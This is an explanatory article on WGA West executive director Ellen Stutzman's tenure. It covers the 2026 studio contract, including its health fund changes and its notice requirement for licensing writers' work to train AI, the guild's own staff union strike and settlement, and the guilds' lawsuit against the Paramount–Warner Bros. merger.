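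This is a reasonable answer about outside technology companies that use scripts without permission, but it doesn't cover a studio that trains its own AI on scripts it owns or sells an AI company the right to use them. Keyser told August that the guild's position toward the studios was "much more complex", because the studios had rights as owners, the writers had rights under their contract, and the two sides still had to work out the balance.

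## What has she done as executive director since November 2023?

The guild's board appointed Stutzman executive director on November 3, 2023, less than a month after members ratified the contract that followed the strike. Young left when his own contract ended. Patric Verrone, a former president, said in the guild's announcement that every executive director but one had begun the job by leading a writers' strike, and that Stutzman had already led one. She has not led another since, but the guild's own employees went on strike against her management in 2026.

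Members voted on her appointment in September 2024, alongside the board election. They approved it by 2,279 votes to 72, according to WGA West's *Writers Guild of America West Announces Results of 2024 Board of Directors* (2024).

The post gives her more freedom as an employer than as a negotiator. In talks with the studios, she needs the approval of a committee of writers. But the guild's constitution puts the executive director in charge of staff and operations, and the board has no role in employee relations or in bargaining with the staff's union. Stutzman only keeps the board informed, according to WGA West's *WGAW's Staff Union Negotiations* (2026). TheWrap's *Writers Guild Staff Union Reaches Tentative Agreement With WGA* (2026) still listed her as executive director in May 2026, when it reported the end of the staff union dispute.

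### The 2026 contract

Stutzman was chief negotiator again when talks with the AMPTP opened on March 16, 2026. August and the television writer Danielle Sanchez-Witzel chaired the committee. The main issue was the health fund, which Stutzman knew from her time as a trustee. The fund's income depends on writers' earnings, so it falls when studios order fewer shows. The plan's in-network costs had risen 13% a year since 2019, according to the WGA (2026). TheWrap's *WGA Reaches Tentative Deal With Studios and Streamers on 4-Year Contract* reported that the fund lost a combined $122 million in 2023 and 2024 because of rising costs and the loss of work that followed the writers' strike.

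The two sides reached a tentative deal on April 4. Studios' health contribution rises from 13% of covered pay to 16.25% in the first year and 16.75% in the second. The contract also raises the caps on how much of a writer's pay counts, with the cap for a film going from $250,000 to $400,000 by May 2028. For a screenwriter paid $400,000 on one project, a studio owed the health fund $32,500 under the old terms and will owe $67,000 from May 2028.

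The WGA projects that the fund will receive at least $321 million in additional contributions over four years. Of this, $280 million is new money from the companies, and the rest comes from a parental leave fund that had been taking in much more than it paid out. The total averages about $80 million a year, compared with average losses of $61 million in 2023 and 2024. That margin will not last long if costs keep growing at 13% a year, so the deal also cuts benefits.

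Writers will start paying a premium for their own coverage in January 2027. The most a writer can owe in a year for in-network care on the main plan will rise from $1,000 to $2,500. The earnings needed to qualify for coverage will rise from $46,759 in mid-2025 to $53,773 in July 2027.

The changes are hardest on writers with irregular work. Writers earn points in good years and, once they have ten, can use them to stay covered between jobs. Ten points now provide a year of coverage. From 2027 they will provide seven and a half months on the main plan, or a year on a new plan with a narrower choice of doctors. Points will also be harder to earn. A writer who makes $130,000 a year now gets two points but will get none under the new rules. The WGA justifies the changes on the grounds that a writer has to earn nearly $190,000 a year to generate contributions that cover the average cost of care,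 and many who qualify earn less.

Outside the health plan, most of the gains extend terms from 2023. For projects released after January 1, 2027, the bonus for a streaming hit rises from 50% to 75% of the fixed residual. For a one-hour episode on the largest services, the bonus will be at least $24,622, up from $16,415. The guaranteed second draft now covers screenwriters paid up to 225% of the minimum, up from 200%. Screenwriters also get a new, higher minimum for "page-one" rewrites, in which they replace all or nearly all of an existing script.

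The guilds' negotiators had also told TheWrap that they would seek higher minimum staffing on streaming shows. The WGA's summary lists no increase in the size of writers' rooms. It does list the extension to streaming and pay television of a requirement to employ two writers besides the showrunner during production, if the room and the production overlap for up to three weeks.

### A quicker negotiation than 2023

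| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Talks opened | March 20 | March 16 |
| Tentative deal | September 24 | April 4 |
| Writers' strike | 148 days | None |
| Length of contract | 3 years | 4 years |
| General raises in minimum pay | 5%, 4%, 3.5% | 1.5%, 3%, 3%, 3% |
| Votes in favor | 99% | 90.38% |
| Votes cast | About 9,000 | 4,738 |

Stutzman had less need than in 2023 to hold out for the hardest demands, because the companies were willing to pay for the most important one if they got something in return. In TheWrap's *WGA, AMPTP Make Tentative Agreement Official* (2026), one insider said discussions of the health plan began immediately. Another called the early exchanges "way more productive" than in past rounds and credited the AMPTP's new chief negotiator, Greg Hessinger. Both spoke anonymously, and TheWrap reports no comment from either on how Stutzman bargained.

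Members ratified the contract on April 24 by 4,282 votes to 456, the WGA (2026) announced. Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract* (2026) reported that turnout was a little over half the 2023 level. The lower turnout is weak evidence of discontent, since members had no strike to end this time and the staff who usually organize meetings about a new contract were on strike themselves.

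### Was the fourth year worth it?

The companies had pushed for a five-year contract, Broadcast reported, and the guilds settled on four years. The committee agreed to the extra year to get "historically high" increases in health contributions and caps, according to WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* (2026). The figures support that description. New company money in the 2026 contract averages $70 million a year, compared with the $22 million a year ($66 million over three years) expected from the guilds' last push for health money, in 2017.

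But minimum pay will grow more slowly. The general raises compound to about 11% over four years, compared with 13% over three years for the 2023 raises. Hollywood's unions have also benefited from short contracts. TheWrap noted that three-year terms, customary since the 1940s, let them renegotiate as reruns, home video and streaming changed how studios made money. The guild's next regular chance to renegotiate will not come until 2030.

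Marc Wells criticized the 2026 deals much more harshly in the World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026), writing that the writers', actors' and directors' unions had "abjectly surrendered". The Hollywood Reporter had attributed the quiet year to the shortage of work, the unions' need for health funding and new leaders on both sides. Wells replied that workers have more reason to fight when employers are cutting jobs.

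The site belongs to a Trotskyist movement that regards union leaders as extensions of management, so its verdict on this contract was predictable. Wells is right that weakness explains much of the deal, as writers accepted small raises and reduced benefits because work was scarce. But a strike would have been a poor way to rescue the health fund, since writers generate few contributions while they are not working. On the health money alone, the fourth year looks like a reasonable trade. It is harder to defend on AI, where the terms are thin and the technology will have changed a great deal by 2030.

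### The new AI terms

The contract keeps all the protections from 2023 and adds one requirement. According to the WGA, a company must give the guild written notice if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system to create outputs. The guild can then ask to discuss the license with the company, including any payment to writers. The requirement covers both scripts and the films and shows made from them.

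The guilds had wanted a formula for paying writers when studios license their material to AI companies. AMPTP insiders had warned TheWrap that this would meet significant pushback, and the summary contains no such formula. According to the summary, a studio has to disclose a license and may have to discuss it. The summary lists no requirement to pay writers and no right for the guild to block the deal. It also doesn't mention studios that train their own AI on scripts they own, a case Stutzman had left open in her 2023 interview.

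The notice is still useful, because the guild can't object to a license it doesn't know about.

### The staff union's strike

The guild negotiated all this while its own employees picketed the building. Its non-supervisory staff had asked it to recognize their union on April 22, 2025, and it agreed the same day. The Writers Guild Staff Union covers about 115 employees, whose jobs include processing residuals and claims for late pay, but not the roughly 50 managers, supervisors and confidential staff. It is part of the Pacific Northwest Staff Union, which represents people who work for unions and non-profits.

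The guild and its staff union began bargaining over a first contract on September 9, 2025. The union had already filed a charge against the guild with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces private-sector labor law. In January 2026, 82% of the union's members voted to authorize a strike, and the union went on strike on February 17.

The staff union said management had "surveilled workers for union activity", fired union supporters and engaged in surface bargaining, which means attending talks without intending to reach a deal. The guild called the charges "without merit" and said it had made comprehensive proposals over 19 sessions, according to TheWrap's *WGA West Staff Goes on Strike Against Union Management*.

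The retaliation claim concerns three firings. In *WGA Members Throw Support Behind Striking Guild Staffers* (TheWrap, 2026), the staff union says the guild fired one employee the day before the union went public in April 2025 and two more that November, during the talks. WGA West replied that the first firing was for poor performance and came before the union drive. That timing doesn't rule out retaliation, because managers can learn of a union drive before it is public. The guild said the other two firings were for cause and that the staff union had turned down its offer to have an arbitrator review them.

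The number of sessions is weak evidence about surface bargaining, since the complaint was about what happened in them. Kayley Nagle, a member of the staff union's bargaining committee, told TheWrap that her side would spend five hours on a full response and management would "come back in 10 minutes". But the guild did improve its offer, which began with raises of 3% a year. By March 11 it was offering 4% backdated to January, on top of 3% already paid in August 2025, and a further 4% in each of the next two Augusts. It also offered a pay scale like the one for staff at the Writers Guild of America East. The first-year increases came to $800,000 on a payroll of about $9 million.

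The staff union rejected this offer. According to the guild, the union was still demanding the right to strike during the contract, an expiration date that matched the next studio talks (then expected in 2029), and the return of the three dismissed employees. The staff union said the obstacle was the guild's refusal to protect jobs and seniority.

Many writers took the employees' side. About 120 people joined a picket line on February 24, and Phillip Walker, one of the guild's captains, told TheWrap that the union needed to "practice what it preaches". The guild closed its headquarters and canceled its awards ceremony in Los Angeles. Mulroney, by then president, said she would not ask guests to cross a picket line.

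### Stutzman's part in the dispute

Two days after the March 11 session, Stutzman wrote to members that it was "always a union's right to decide when to take a deal". She said the guild would turn its full attention to the studio talks, due to open the following Monday. The staff union had threatened to picket the talks, but Stutzman told members that she, as chief negotiator, would bargain anyway, along with the negotiating committee and the executive staff, according to TheWrap's *WGA West Boosts Offer to Striking Staff Union, but Deal Is Rejected* (2026). The employees then picketed outside the talks, and the writers' negotiators had to cross the picket line.

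The staff union responded on Instagram that management had met with it on March 11 "once again without Ellen". It said the two sides had started to make real progress until management called the next morning with an ultimatum to drop seniority and job protections.

Stutzman's absence from the bargaining probably slowed it, but it is not evidence of bad faith. Executives often leave bargaining to others, and the studio talks were only days away. Still, the constitution gave her this decision, and she had seen in 2023 how much faster talks could move once the people with authority joined them.

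Around the time of the studio deal, the guild moved to end the strikers' health coverage, according to TheWrap. Ulaby (2026) reported in *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* that the staff union said members had lost their insurance. Full-time staff get their coverage from the same fund that Stutzman was negotiating to save.

On April 28 the guild declared an impasse, which under American labor law can let an employer impose its final offer. The guild said its April 8 offer was final and refused the staff union's requests for an arbiter. After several more days of talks, the two sides reached a tentative agreement on May 8.

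### The settlement

The staff union announced raises of at least 12% over three years, including 8% in 2026. The lowest salary rises from $43,000 to $57,000, backdated to August 2025. The contract requires just cause for discipline and gives weight to seniority in layoffs. It also protects staff positions from replacement by AI, temporary employees or contractors.

The general raises, three increases of 4% with two of them in 2026, match the guild's March 11 offer, which also included the pay scale. The clearest gain from the last eight weeks of the strike was seniority, which the staff union said management had told it to drop in March. TheWrap confirms that the guild changed its terms on seniority after calling its offer final. In return, the employees accepted a no-strike clause, although the staff union says it protects "concerted activity", employees' right to act together over their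 working conditions. The staff union's list of gains does not mention the three dismissed employees.

The guild had proposed AI job protection well before the settlement. The dispute had been over the staff union's proposal to stop the guild from using AI to watch employees or measure their performance. The guild objected that the wording could ban tools it already used to track calls and attendance and to protect members' information. The staff union's summary of the deal mentions replacing employees with AI but not monitoring them. The deal gave the guild's employees a promise about their jobs that writers still lack.

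The staff union's bargaining committee recommended the deal, and the strike was to end once members ratified it. TheWrap's report came out before that vote and gives no outcome for the labor board charges.

### The Paramount–Warner Bros. lawsuit

In July 2026 the two guilds sued to block Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. Their case rests on a concern about too few buyers that Stutzman had raised with regulators as head of research. The combined company would have 35% of the market for writing expected blockbusters, according to WGA's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Mulroney and the writers David Koepp, Adam McKay, Shawn Ryan and Michael Schur gave declarations supporting the motion, but Stutzman, who had testified for the guild in the agency case, did not. The WGA (2026) announced that the companies had agreed on July 24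 to put the merger on hold until June 1, 2027, or until the guilds' case and a parallel one by state attorneys general are decided, whichever comes first.
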